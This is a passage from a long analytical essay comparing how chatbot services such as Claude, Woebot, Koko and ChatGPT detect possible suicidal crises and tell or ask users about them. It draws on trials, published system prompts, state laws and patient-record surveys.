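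Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of the control group. The odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18), so the tailored message had no clear effect on whether people pressed it. The message slightly raised how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later, with an average of 2.78 on a five-point scale in the intervention group and 2.55 in the control group. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether anyone contacted it.

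The Dutch trial was large enough to detect an effect like Koko's. In its protocol, which has the same main title, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) calculated the sample size by assuming that 49% of the intervention group and 39% of the control group would contact the helpline. Those shares correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.5, well above the top of the interval they found.

The two trials differ enough that both results could be right. Koko's follow-up covered several hours, while the Dutch researchers counted immediate clicks. The Dutch trial also left out the people most willing to seek help.

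Koko's control group was never asked how likely they were to use the services, whereas both Dutch groups answered that question and gave a reason for holding back. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledged that their question might have had an effect of its own, and they found no link between the worries people read about and whether those people later used a service. If the question was what helped, the Dutch trial would have found no difference between its groups, because both had answered one. This is speculative, but a provider could easily test it by adding a question to some banners.

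Neither trial shows that a banner is better than no banner. Users in both trials also knew they had been assessed, because Koko's app asked them about their crisis and the Dutch participants had chosen to take a test. Claude's users may be discussing something else when the panel opens.

### The price of an unneeded banner

People often object that automatic referrals feel like a brush-off, and Koko's data give this some support. Only 21.8% of the treatment group said they were very likely to use the services. Among the rest, the most common reason was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), and 42.5% didn't want the police called. Someone who wants to talk and gets a phone number may well conclude that the chatbot would rather they talked to somebody else.

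Other users doubt that the help is meant for them, or that it would work, and a list of phone numbers doesn't address either doubt. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason, chosen by 27%, was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". In a pilot for that trial, the most common answer from high-risk test-takers was that talking to a counsellor wouldn't help.

User reviews provide similar but less direct evidence. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* (Haque and Rubya, 2023) analysed 6,245 reviews of ten mental-health chatbots. Users liked being able to share sensitive things without feeling judged, and they lost interest when a chatbot responded badly or made assumptions about their personality. An unexplained crisis panel could easily seem like one of those assumptions. But app reviews can't show how many people leave because of an unwanted referral, and people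 using a mental-health app probably expect helplines more than Claude's users do.

Repetition could make the problem worse, because people learn to close panels they see often. With the two-hour gap, someone who writes about suicide for eight hours would see the banner about four times, which is tolerable. But a user who dismisses the banner at nine while researching an essay, and is in real danger at ten, won't see it again until about eleven. Until then, only Claude's replies can offer a helpline.

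The main reply to these objections is that an unneeded banner is a minor inconvenience. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Closing the banner takes a second, and even a small chance of getting a suicidal person to a helpline justifies asking many other users to do that.

Koko's data also suggest that some banners that seem unnecessary are needed. Of the flagged users, 281 told the app that it had misclassified them. In this group, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service, about the same share as in the whole control group. Some may have denied being in crisis because they feared the consequences of admitting it. Others may have been fine and looked at the services anyway, and the survey responses don't distinguish between the two groups.

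Another 264 users, one in six of those flagged, said they had been writing about somebody else. Of those who answered the follow-up, 47.8% had used a service. An offer of help without a stated judgement suits these users well, because a message telling them they were in crisis would have been wrong and might have put them off resources they wanted for a friend.

The reply is convincing if a user sees the banner once, but less convincing if they see it forty times. It also assumes that the flag does nothing except show the banner. If the flag also made Claude more restrictive or sent the conversation to a member of staff, a false positive would do more than take up a second of the user's time, and the user would have good reason to want to know about the flag.

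### What the law requires

Two American states require some chatbot companies to offer crisis referrals. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must publish its details on their websites. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

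New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It covers AI companions that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either.

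Neither referral duty requires the operator to tell users that they have been classified. A panel reading "free support is available", with a phone number, would probably satisfy both. But these laws rule out complete silence for the products they cover, because an operator that detects suicidal thoughts has to show the user something. Whether a general assistant such as Claude counts as a companion is debatable. California's definition depends partly on what a chatbot can do, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

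In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and New York can seek up to $15,000 a day. Neither state's referral duty penalises unnecessary referrals, so a cautious operator has a reason to lower its threshold and show more banners, accepting more false positives.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, without identifying users, and the state will publish the data. The data will show how often the notices appear, but not how often they are right. The referral section may change before then. A children's safety bill, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would amend it. The State Assembly passed the bill on 31 August 2026 and sent it back to the Senate.

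Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. It doesn't require them to disclose what the system has concluded about those people. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which means data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The content of a typed message isn't normally biometric data, so the duty almost certainly doesn't cover a classifier that only reads text. It could cover a system that inferred distress from the sound of a user's voice.

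### The three users and the banner

If the oblique writer asks only about his dog and his bank account, the classifier will probably miss him and no banner will appear. If one does appear, he learns that his last message was too revealing and can word the next one differently, but he also sees a helpline he didn't have to ask for. He might insist that he is fine, but some Koko users who did so later said they had used a crisis service. The banner is more likely to help him than notice on request, which let him check his wording but gave him no phone number.

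The novelist will see the banner regularly, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag scenes like hers. She can close it each time, but Anthropic's help page describes no setting for turning it off and doesn't cover whether the flag also affects Claude's replies. If those replies turn stiff in chapter nine, the cause might be the flag or Claude's training, and she can't tell which from the banner.

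The user with the shared device is more exposed than she was with ChatGPT's routing. Her partner could be sitting next to her when a suicide helpline appears above her question about insomnia. She can truthfully say that the panel also appears for novels and essays, but a controlling partner may not care why it appeared. Using the resources could leave further traces, such as a text conversation with 988 or a safety plan in the browser's history.

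The help page answers part of her most urgent question: Anthropic hasn't sent her conversation to the helpline, and helplines generally keep calls confidential unless they believe someone is in immediate, serious danger. It doesn't explain whether Anthropic itself would ever contact anyone about her. To read it, she also has to open a page about crisis support on a phone that her partner checks.

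## Claude and Woebot: saying or asking in conversation what was noticed

Users who see Claude's crisis banner have to guess why it appeared. A chatbot can also raise the matter in conversation, either by telling the user what it has noticed or by asking whether something is wrong. Anthropic's instructions mostly steer Claude towards telling. Woebot, a chatbot that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), instead asked teenagers in a hospital trial whether they were in crisis. Its procedure was to alert staff only if they said yes.

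### Observing, asking and diagnosing

Suppose a user has written, over the course of an evening, that she can't sleep and that her family would be better off without her. A chatbot could reply with any of these lines:

- An observation: "You've mentioned not sleeping and feeling like a burden."
- A question: "Are you thinking about suicide?"
- A diagnosis: "You are in crisis."

The user can check the observation by scrolling up, so she can see what the concern is based on and say if the chatbot has misread her. But she also learns the most from it about what to leave out next time. The question lets her answer for herself, though it isn't neutral, because people rarely ask a stranger about suicide without a reason and she will probably guess why the chatbot asked. The diagnosis labels her in a way she can only accept or reject, and if it is based on a crisis flag, it is usually false.

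A chatbot can combine an observation with a question. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, tested two versions of Woebot on 160 adults in 2023. Both versions summed up the user's problem and asked whether the summary was right. When one user wrote that the day had been stressful and they were depressed, the chatbot replied that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and asked, "Is that right?" Users accepted 286 of 292 summaries (98%) from the version with a language model, and 178 of 258 (69%) from the version that followed fixed rules. So people seem willing to correct a chatbot that gets an everyday problem wrong. They may be less willing to correct a wrong guess about suicide, or to admit that a guess is right.

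Observations can also be clumsy. Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, asked eight mental health professionals to act as clients with Wysa, a mental-health chatbot, and Replika, a companion chatbot. Some complained that Wysa repeated their words back to them, which they took as a sign that it hadn't understood. One strongly objected to the word "indulge" in connection with sadness, so a single verb can make a chatbot sound judgemental even when it says nothing close to a diagnosis.

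### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation in the Claude apps. The version of 1 September 2026 (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026) says that if users show signs of mania, psychosis or dissociation without realising it, Claude should "share its concerns with the person openly" and can suggest that they talk to a professional or someone they trust.

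The same prompt bars Claude from diagnosing users. Claude must not name a mental-health condition that the user hasn't disclosed, even in passing, and it "avoids making claims about any individual's mental state". Anthropic's reason is that Claude knows only what the user has typed and can't verify it. If the user mentions their own depression, Claude can use the word too.

The natural way for Claude to share a worry about possible mania without making a claim about the user's mental state is to mention something the user said, as in "You've told me you've slept two hours since Sunday, and that worries me." But Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation" when signs of a problem build up over time. Read strictly, that would rule out mentioning even one detail. Claude could then say only "I'm worried about you," which gives the user as little to correct as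 the banner does. Anthropic probably wants to stop Claude from reciting a list of alarming messages or reviewing its own earlier replies, and mentioning one detail hardly amounts to either.

A vague expression of concern also reveals less about what caused it. Anthropic gives this reason in the child safety part of the prompt, where it tells Claude to state the principle behind a refusal but not the cues it noticed, because explaining them teaches people how to rephrase. Anthropic doesn't give that reason in its instructions on distress, where the situation is different because a user might need to know what Claude noticed in order to recognise it in themselves.

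Whether Claude should ask about suicide is less clear. Under the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude was to avoid "safety assessment questions" if it suspected a crisis, and instead express its concern directly and offer resources. The wellbeing section of the September prompt for Fable 5.1 omits that line and adds the rule against claims about mental states. Anthropic's written guidance has therefore changed, although the two prompts are for different models.

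The published prompt may also leave out relevant instructions. In September, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentions (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). The reply described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish with the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one makes it risky to conclude much from the absence of an instruction in the published prompt.

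Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on the model's values that the company published in January 2026, lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Someone who makes that request and still gets the suggestion can infer, without being told, that Claude has detected signs of risk.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to delusions and mania. In October 2025 it expanded the self-harm section of its *Model Spec*, its published rules for how its models should behave, to cover signs of both. In the examples it added, the model acknowledges the user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or could be harmful.

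The wording of a system prompt seems to matter. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported some regressions in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the Claude.ai prompt had largely addressed them. People who use Claude through other companies' products don't get those updates, because the prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps.

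Anthropic's published test scores, however, measure Claude without the system prompt. In its tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, among other behaviours. This needn't conflict with the April instruction, since a clarifying question such as "What happened this week?" doesn't assess risk as "Do you have a plan?" does. In a harder test, Claude had to take over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The scores are encouraging for users whose distress emerges late, but a response can be appropriate without telling the user what Claude noticed.

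Anthropic has acknowledged that the industry is still working out standards for these conversations. The changes between April and September fit that description.

### Woebot's question before an alert

*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for the Woebot trial, which took place at a children's hospital in the south-eastern United States with patients aged 13 to 17 who had depression or anxiety. The researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

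Woebot's software checked what the teenagers typed against a list of words and phrases that people might use in a crisis. After a match, Woebot reminded the teenager that it wasn't a crisis service and listed helplines. It then asked whether they were in crisis. If the teenager said yes, Woebot told them it would notify someone on the hospital's care team, and sent an alert to clinicians who were on call day and night.

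Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) reported on 141 teenagers in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, the results paper with the same main title. For four weeks, 71 had the app and 70 had group therapy by video. The app set off the safety procedure three times. One teenager was asking for help for a friend, and another wanted to make sure they got the gift card for completing the study's questionnaires. A third had written about "dyed" hair, which apparently matched "dye" on the list, probably included as a misspelling of "die".

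None of these was the teenager's own crisis. Gleason and colleagues report that all three led to the planned follow-up, which should have required the teenager to say yes each time, though they don't state that this happened. If the teenagers did say yes, the question failed to stop three false positives. They may have had sensible reasons. Someone frightened for a friend, or unable to contact the study team, might say yes because it looks like the quickest way to reach a person.

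Gleason and colleagues don't report how many teenagers answered no, which would be the most useful number for judging the question. The question might have filtered out dozens of false positives or none. The trial also can't show how honestly a teenager in danger would answer, because the researchers had excluded the patients at highest risk. They describe a small number of "false-negative" results as reassuring, but they seem to mean the three false alarms, whereas a false negative would be a crisis that the software missed.

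The trial compared the app with group therapy on symptoms of depression, so it didn't test the question either. The app did no worse, within a margin the researchers had set beforehand. Woebot Health, which made the chatbot, employed some of the authors.

In the 2023 trial with adults, a flag triggered much less. Users could choose to view a list of helplines, but Woebot didn't ask them to confirm anything and didn't alert anyone. Over two weeks, the classifier flagged 33 of 159 participants (21%) at least once, although that trial too had excluded people with recent plans, intent or attempts. Campellone and colleagues don't report how many flags were correct.

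A service can tolerate being wrong about a fifth of its users if they only see an optional list of helplines, but phoning those users' families by mistake would be much more serious. The two trials used different detection software, so the adult figure doesn't show how many teenagers Woebot flagged, but it does show why a service might want to check a flag before phoning anyone.

### What a "yes" is worth

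The earlier hypothetical example had 10,890 flagged conversations, 900 from people in crisis and 9,990 from people who were fine. Suppose the chatbot asks each user whether they are in crisis, and contacts staff only if they say yes. Suppose 60% of the people in crisis say yes, and so do 2% of the others, perhaps because they want to talk to a person. Staff then get 540 correct alerts and about 200 false ones.

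The question has raised the share of correct alerts from 8% to 73%. It does this by multiplying the odds that a flag is right by the ratio of the two "yes" rates:

$$\frac{900}{9{,}990}\times\frac{0.60}{0.02}\approx 2.7$$

There are now 2.7 correct alerts for every false one. This ratio depends heavily on the invented 2%. If instead 10% of the people who were fine said yes, there would be about 1,000 false alerts and only 35% of alerts would be correct.

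The drawback is that 360 people in crisis say no, on top of the 100 the classifier had already missed. In the next table, the 2% stays fixed while the number of people in crisis who say yes varies.

| People in crisis who say yes | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | People in crisis with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 200 | 78% | 280 |
| 60% | 540 | 200 | 73% | 460 |
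| 40% | 360 | 200 | 64% | 640 |
| 20% | 180 | 200 | 47% | 820 |

As honesty falls from 80% to 40%, the alerts still look fairly accurate, but the number of people with no alert more than doubles. A provider could easily miss this if it measured only the accuracy of its alerts. It would also have to follow up the people who said no. When the Koko researchers did this, many of those who replied said they had used a crisis service.

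Even an honest user could answer "no" to Woebot's question, because someone who has calmly settled on a date for suicide might not think of themselves as in crisis. "Are you thinking about suicide?" is harder to misunderstand, but more alarming for the teenager with dyed hair.

Other safeguards can remain in place after a user answers "no". Woebot had already shown the helplines before it asked, and the study team phoned the teenagers' caregivers every two weeks. A provider could also leave the helplines on the screen, or ask again if the user later wrote something new and worrying. But if the service does exactly what it would have done after a "yes", the question is a sham, and users will soon realize it. The reasonable compromise is probably that a "no" stops the provider from contacting other people but not from offering help.

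Users also need to know what a "yes" will do before they say it. Woebot told teenagers about the alert only after they had confirmed. They and their caregivers had agreed to the alerts when they joined the study, but a distressed 14-year-old may not remember a consent form from three weeks earlier. The form also may not have specified who would be called. Chiauzzi and colleagues planned for the clinician to contact the teenager, but Gleason and colleagues describe a procedure in which staff contacted the caregiver.

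It would be fairer to ask, "Are you thinking about suicide? If you say yes, a nurse from the hospital will phone you and your mum." Fewer teenagers would almost certainly say yes, and some of those who no longer did would be in real danger. Leaving out the second sentence gets more honest answers because users don't know what will happen if they say yes. This stops working once they find out, which is likely because teenagers talk to each other.

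### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Two reviews didn't find significant evidence that asking about suicide does harm, though people often worry that it puts the idea into someone's head. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 papers on adolescents and adults, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after the questions. In *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, DeCou and Schumann (2018) pooled results and didn't find a significant harmful effect from the assessment itself.

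*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) describes one of the best experiments on whether asking about suicide does harm. The researchers surveyed 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State and included questions about suicide in only some of the surveys. Students who were asked about suicide were no more distressed than the others, either straight afterwards or two days later, and were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. The questions seemed, if anything, to help students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before.

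This result is encouraging for the use of chatbots. The students answered a questionnaire, and it did not appear to harm them, which suggests that the questions can be harmless even when no kind and skilled person is asking them.

But a school survey puts the same questions to a whole class, so no student has reason to feel singled out, while a chatbot asks because of something the user wrote. The studies also measured distress and suicidal thoughts, but a user who felt labelled might stop confiding in the chatbot without showing either. People in a study have agreed to take part, and researchers usually arrange help for anyone who turns out to be at risk, whereas a chatbot that asks at midnight may have only a phone number to offer a user who says yes.

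The fear of planting the idea is therefore a weak reason for a chatbot not to ask, though an average over many people can't rule out harm to a few. It is still unknown whether asking drives people away. Someone could test this by randomly varying whether a chatbot asks and checking who keeps talking.

### The proposal that chatbots should ask

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, want chatbots to behave more like community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders, who have no clinical training but learn to recognise the signs of a crisis, calm the person down and connect them to support. A chatbot that noticed such signs would ask the user directly about their level of risk and respond in proportion. It would keep talking to work out a realistic next step with the user, and might help them rehearse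 a call to a helpline.

They criticize the standard reply that refuses to go on and gives a helpline number. They think companies use it mainly to avoid liability, and that a teenager who is opening up for the first time may take it as a rejection. Asking would help, because a chatbot that doesn't ask has to give the same reply to someone who has had a dreadful day and someone who has chosen a suicide method.

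The weak point is the comparison with human helpers. A teacher who asks a pupil about suicide can walk her to the school counsellor and check on her the next morning. A general-purpose chatbot usually can't do either, which may be why Anthropic told Claude in April to avoid such questions, though the company gave no reason. Woebot's question made more sense than it would from most chatbots because a clinician was on call to act on the answer.

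Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge that users might come to rely too much on a chatbot that seems to understand them, and that questions about suicide would be awkward from a chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien, whether or not it stayed in character. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents, and they want chatbots to recommend emergency care when it is needed, even if the user objects. They haven't tested the proposal as a whole.

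Some support for it comes from people who have turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected accounts from 53 of them and interviewed 16 mental health experts for *Seeking Late-Night Lifelines*. People turned to chatbots because they couldn't get professional help or were afraid of burdening others. According to Kaveladze and colleagues' summary of the survey, most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals elsewhere, and worried less about possible harms.

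That suggests many people in crisis would put up with a direct question if it led to more help. But the survey didn't compare people whose chatbot had asked with people whose chatbot hadn't. People who felt insulted and closed the app may also be less inclined to tell researchers about it. The survey isn't independent support for the proposal, because its ten authors are all among the proposal's fourteen.

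The proposal lists several competing interests. Microsoft Research supported the work, and seven authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing. Two authors work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Jessica Schleider co-founded Navi and has been an unpaid adviser to Koko. The proposal would also give legal protection to developers that follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which could benefit Microsoft. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but it would be good for somebody else to test it.

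### When the model doesn't know about the flag

When Claude tells a user that it is worried, it is probably relying on its own reading of the conversation. A separate classifier opens the crisis banner, and Claude may never learn its result. But the September prompt lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send Claude when a classifier fires or another condition is met. None of their names refers to suicide or self-harm, though a general one such as "system_warning" could be used to tell Claude about the result.

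The classifier and the model can therefore give the user conflicting signals. A helpline panel might open while Claude carries on with chapter nine, or Claude might express concern when no panel has appeared. If the user asks, "Do you think I'm suicidal?", Claude could answer, "I don't have any reason to think so." That would be true of Claude's own reading even if the service had just flagged her, but she would reasonably take it as an answer about the whole service.

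Anthropic already tells one model about a different kind of automatic decision. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, it explains that a user may have chosen a Fable model and that safeguards may have sent the request to Opus 5 instead, for example because it touched on cybersecurity. It also includes a passage from its blog that the model can quote to a confused user. The prompt doesn't indicate whether a switch has just happened. Anthropic could easily do the same for the banner, and Claude could then at least explain what the banner is and that it often appears for people who are fine.

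Passing on the flag itself is riskier. If Anthropic told Claude "this user may be suicidal" after every flag, and the flags were as unreliable as in the hypothetical example, Claude would express concern to eleven people who were fine for each one in crisis. Having the model and the classifier judge conversations separately is also useful because they make different mistakes. Ash's conversational model, for example, offered help in nearly all the confirmed cases that its classifier missed. A model that deferred to the classifier might not have offered help in some of them.

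In the 2023 trial, Woebot didn't send messages to the language model if the classifier flagged them. This was a sensible precaution with the models of the time, because it kept an unpredictable model away from the most dangerous messages. But it also meant that the model never read what might have been the most important thing the user wrote.

A workable compromise might be to tell the model that a filter flagged a particular message, that the filter is usually wrong, and that the model should rely on its own reading. If the user asked, the model could then truthfully report both the filter's result and its own judgement.

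### The three users, told and asked

Claude is more likely than a list of words to pick up indirect signs of a crisis. Woebot's list would almost certainly miss a question about who should take the dog. The professionals in Moylan and Doherty's study who hinted at suicidal thoughts to Wysa and Replika in 2023 felt they had to be quite direct before either app recognised a crisis. Claude reads the whole conversation, and Anthropic tells it to watch for problems that only become clear as the conversation develops, so it might connect the dog with the bank account.

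If Claude then mentions both, he learns to ask about them in separate chats. If it says only that it is worried, he learns less but can dismiss the concern more easily. Woebot's question would let him stop an alert with one word. It would also let him say yes, which he might do if he has been hoping somebody would notice.

A direct question works for the novelist the first time, because she can truthfully say no and return to her scene. It becomes a problem when the chatbot asks again in the next chapter. A provider could let her "no" apply to the whole book, but someone in danger could use the same setting to stop the question permanently. Claude may also raise the subject with her, because Anthropic tells it to end answers to factual questions about suicide with a note that the topic is sensitive and an offer to help find support if the user is personally affected. The conditional wording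 avoids labeling her as in crisis, though she may be tired of reading it by her tenth research question.

Any concern Claude expresses to the user with the shared device stays in the chat history, where her partner can read it. He can also read her own message about the suicidal thoughts she had years ago, but "I'm worried about you" from the chatbot would give him what looks like an outside opinion.

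A question from a system like Woebot's would be more dangerous, since her partner could pick up the phone and answer yes for her. If she answers it herself, she first needs to know whether a "yes" leads to a phone call and whether he would get it. Claude can't fully reassure her about helplines either, because Anthropic tells it not to make categorical promises about their confidentiality or whether they might involve the authorities. She may well decide that no is the safest answer, whatever the truth is.

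## ChatGPT's account settings: a visible age category and unseen safety summaries

Claude's expressions of concern and Woebot's question reach users in the middle of a conversation, while an entry in the account settings is there whenever users choose to look. ChatGPT's settings show whether OpenAI treats the account holder as under 18. OpenAI hasn't announced a similar entry for its safety summaries, which are short notes on some users' earlier conversations about subjects such as suicide.

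### The age category

OpenAI estimates age from how people use their accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, patterns of use and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections meant for teenagers.

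In January, OpenAI told adults who had ended up with these protections to look under Settings > Account, where they could restore full access with a selfie. The announcement didn't mention notifying them. According to the help page, users now get an email and a prompt in ChatGPT when a new prediction moves their account out of the adult version. The practice seems older than the announcement, because PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in November 2025 that users were already complaining about such emails and in-app notices.

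Adults whose accounts move to the teen version therefore get something close to explicit notice. The settings page matters more to people whose accounts started in the teen version, since OpenAI doesn't describe emailing them. The page shows the user's age category, either under 18 or 18 and over, and users can't edit their date of birth there.

An adult can overturn the result by sending a live selfie or a photo of a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. Italian users may need to send both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction, so the selfie may just replace one age estimate with a better one. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting that account's age.

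Correcting the age category is less simple in practice. OpenAI doesn't offer verification to every account, and a fault in its mobile apps has shown the option to people who can't use it. Some adults also resent having to prove their age. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, one user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. PiunikaWeb described a subscriber who avoided the ID check by replying to the email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, after which OpenAI changed the category by hand.

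The category now has more effects than it did in January. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026, announced break reminders and prompts that steer students away from copying homework answers. A parent who has linked the account can also receive safety notifications in some high-risk situations. Users can't learn all of this from the words "under 18", but they can look up what the category does.

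### What safety summaries record

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are notes that carry safety concerns from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to die, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about his medicines. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses one only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to other people. OpenAI says the notes are not a general long-term memory and that it does not use them to personalise replies.

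OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account, but it hasn't specified the "limited time" for which it keeps one. A user who had a terrible week in March can't tell whether that week still affects ChatGPT's answers in June.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the summaries are useful. In simulated suicide and self-harm cases spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% with the summaries. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

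OpenAI also had the summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The company takes this to mean that they are generally accurate, but an average can hide very different patterns of error. If the scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, either of these would produce 4.34:

$$5-(0.66\times 1)=4.34 \qquad\qquad 5-(0.165\times 4)=4.34$$

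In the first case, two thirds of the summaries lose one point each. In the second, about one in six gets the lowest possible score and the rest get perfect scores. The kind of error also matters, because changing "my character wants to die" to "the user wants to die" is harmful, while getting the day of the week wrong is not. Neither score measures how often the system writes a summary about somebody who is in no danger.

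### Whether users can see or delete them

Users have much more control over ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises replies by storing details such as preferences. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to read, correct and delete a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. But turning memory off does not disable what OpenAI calls "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations.

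Using a temporary chat doesn't avoid safety summaries either. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history and don't create memories, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may still use safety-relevant information from earlier conversations. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but it hasn't said that this limit applies to safety summaries.

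It is unclear from the May announcement and the two help pages whether users can view, export, correct or delete the summaries. OpenAI promises in general terms that people can access, export and delete the conversations and data associated with their accounts, which could include the summaries. But OpenAI may treat them as internal safety records and leave them out of the normal export. Europeans' legal right of access probably covers the summaries even if the export omits them.

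OpenAI answers general data requests quickly. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 access requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company denied 534 of them and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. But these figures predate the announcement of safety summaries by more than a year, so they can't show what a request would return now.

Someone could find out by requesting their data soon after a conversation about suicide, but only if the reply included a summary. A reply without one would be inconclusive, because the system might never have written a summary, the summary might have expired, or OpenAI might have withheld it.

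### Why age is easier to display than crisis

Everyone has an age, so an "Age" line can appear in every account without its presence revealing anything. A line about a crisis that appeared in only some accounts would single out those users. OpenAI could give everyone the line and set it to "none" by default, but any other value would then stand out, and "none" would falsely reassure users in crisis whom the classifier missed. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicide openly without triggering an alert to the linked parent, and a status page might have shown no sign of a crisis either.

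Age also changes slowly and in one direction. OpenAI is still introducing a feature that can automatically remove the protections when a teenager turns 18. A crisis can begin and end in one night, so a status that was correct when recorded may be wrong the next morning.

The biggest difference is that users can prove their age with a passport but have no document that proves they are not in crisis. A psychiatrist's letter only describes how the patient seemed at the last appointment. The user's own word isn't proof either, because someone in danger may also claim to be fine.

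OpenAI's way of correcting ages would not work for crisis classifications. An adult who passes the age check is permanently exempt from age prediction, which is reasonable because adults stay adults. But if a user convinced the provider that she was safe today and became permanently exempt from crisis detection, she would not have that protection the next time she needed it.

### What a crisis dashboard would show

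A crisis dashboard would need to tell users more than the age page does, because the label is less familiar and its effects are harder to see. An entry might look like this hypothetical one:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 October | Helps the user find the conversation without quoting it |
| Category | "A filter for self-harm topics reacted to a conversation." | Describes the text and makes no claim about the person |
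| Effect | "ChatGPT may answer related questions more cautiously. We have not contacted anyone." | Covers what the user can't see from the chat |
| Expiry | "We will delete this note on 11 November." | Replaces "a limited time" with a date |
| Dispute | "Add a comment, or ask a member of staff to review this note." | Lets the user object without having to prove anything |

The comment is probably the most practical way to dispute a note. If a user writes "this was a scene from a novel", ChatGPT can read that alongside the note and interpret her later questions accordingly. Someone in danger could write the same comment, but the note would remain, so the harm would be limited. A staff review could remove a mistaken note, but a stranger would have to read the conversation, and some users would rather leave the mistake in place than allow that.

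### What patients make of their own notes

The closest evidence on records that people can read about themselves at any time comes from patients who read their mental health notes online. Wang, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, analysed a pop-up survey that ran on Norway's national health portal for three weeks in early 2022. They compared 2,008 people who had received mental health care in the previous two years with 7,086 who had received only other kinds of care.

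| Response | Mental health care | Other care |
|---|---|---|
| Access raised their trust in health professionals | 69% | 60% |
| They had felt offended by something in the record | 36% | 12% |
| They had found a mistake | 49% | 27% |
| They had found something missing | 38% | 26% |

The two percentages for mental health care add up to more than 100%, so at least 106 patients must have reported both trust and offence. Reading a record can apparently make someone trust the staff more even if something in it offends them.

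People with more serious problems were more likely to have felt offended. Among those who had been in hospital or received acute mental health care, 59% had felt offended, compared with 21% of those who had seen only a general practitioner. The first group may have had longer records with more to object to, but they are also probably most like the people a crisis classifier is meant to find.

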